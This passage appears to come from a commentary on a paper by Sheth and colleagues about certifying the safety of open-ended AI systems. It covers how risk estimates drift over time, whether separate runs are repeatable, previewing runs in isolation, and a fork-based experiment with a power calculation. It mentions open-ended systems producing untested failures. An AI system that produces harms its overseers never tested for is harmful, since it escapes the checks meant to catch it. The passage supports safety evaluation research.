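R_t(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*_t],

where *h* is the harm and *M*_t is what the observer has learned by then. A safety certificate fails over time if one product has a risk below the acceptable limit but a later product exceeds it. Because an open-ended system must keep producing things that are harder to foresee, they conclude that no single test can cover its future.

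This claim is about consistency over time within a run, and doesn't settle whether separate runs would turn out alike. Even if a run's later products would surprise someone who had watched only its start, they might not surprise someone who had watched another run to the end. If a search were highly repeatable, developers could first run it in isolation to preview what the real run would produce. The preview would be less reliable if the deployed system learned from users or the internet, because its tasks would differ from those in the isolated run.

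Sheth and colleagues doubt that open-ended systems can be repeated, partly because researchers can't easily recreate the intermediate states and the feedback from the environment. Saving snapshots largely solves this in a closed simulator, but not for an agent that has been exchanging emails with real people.

Sheth and colleagues also answer three objections to their call for caution. Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperation by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in longer, less constrained ones. Other researchers value open-ended search as a safety tool because it can generate varied attacks for testing models. Sheth and colleagues agree, but note that the same inventiveness can produce failures nobody has tested for. The most sceptical critics think that constraints on such systems will either fail or destroy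 what makes them useful. Sheth and colleagues respond that early analysis can preserve the benefits and avoid a harsher reaction later. This response doesn't show that any particular constraint would work.

Researchers could test that directly by adding a constraint to half the forks of a search, then comparing the harm and the useful discoveries in the two halves. Sheth and colleagues warn that cascading effects make it difficult to trace a difference between two runs to its cause. This is a serious problem for a single pair of runs, but averaging over many forks reduces it. If failure rates vary between forks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the constraint lowers the average by 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 63 forks with the constraint and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.
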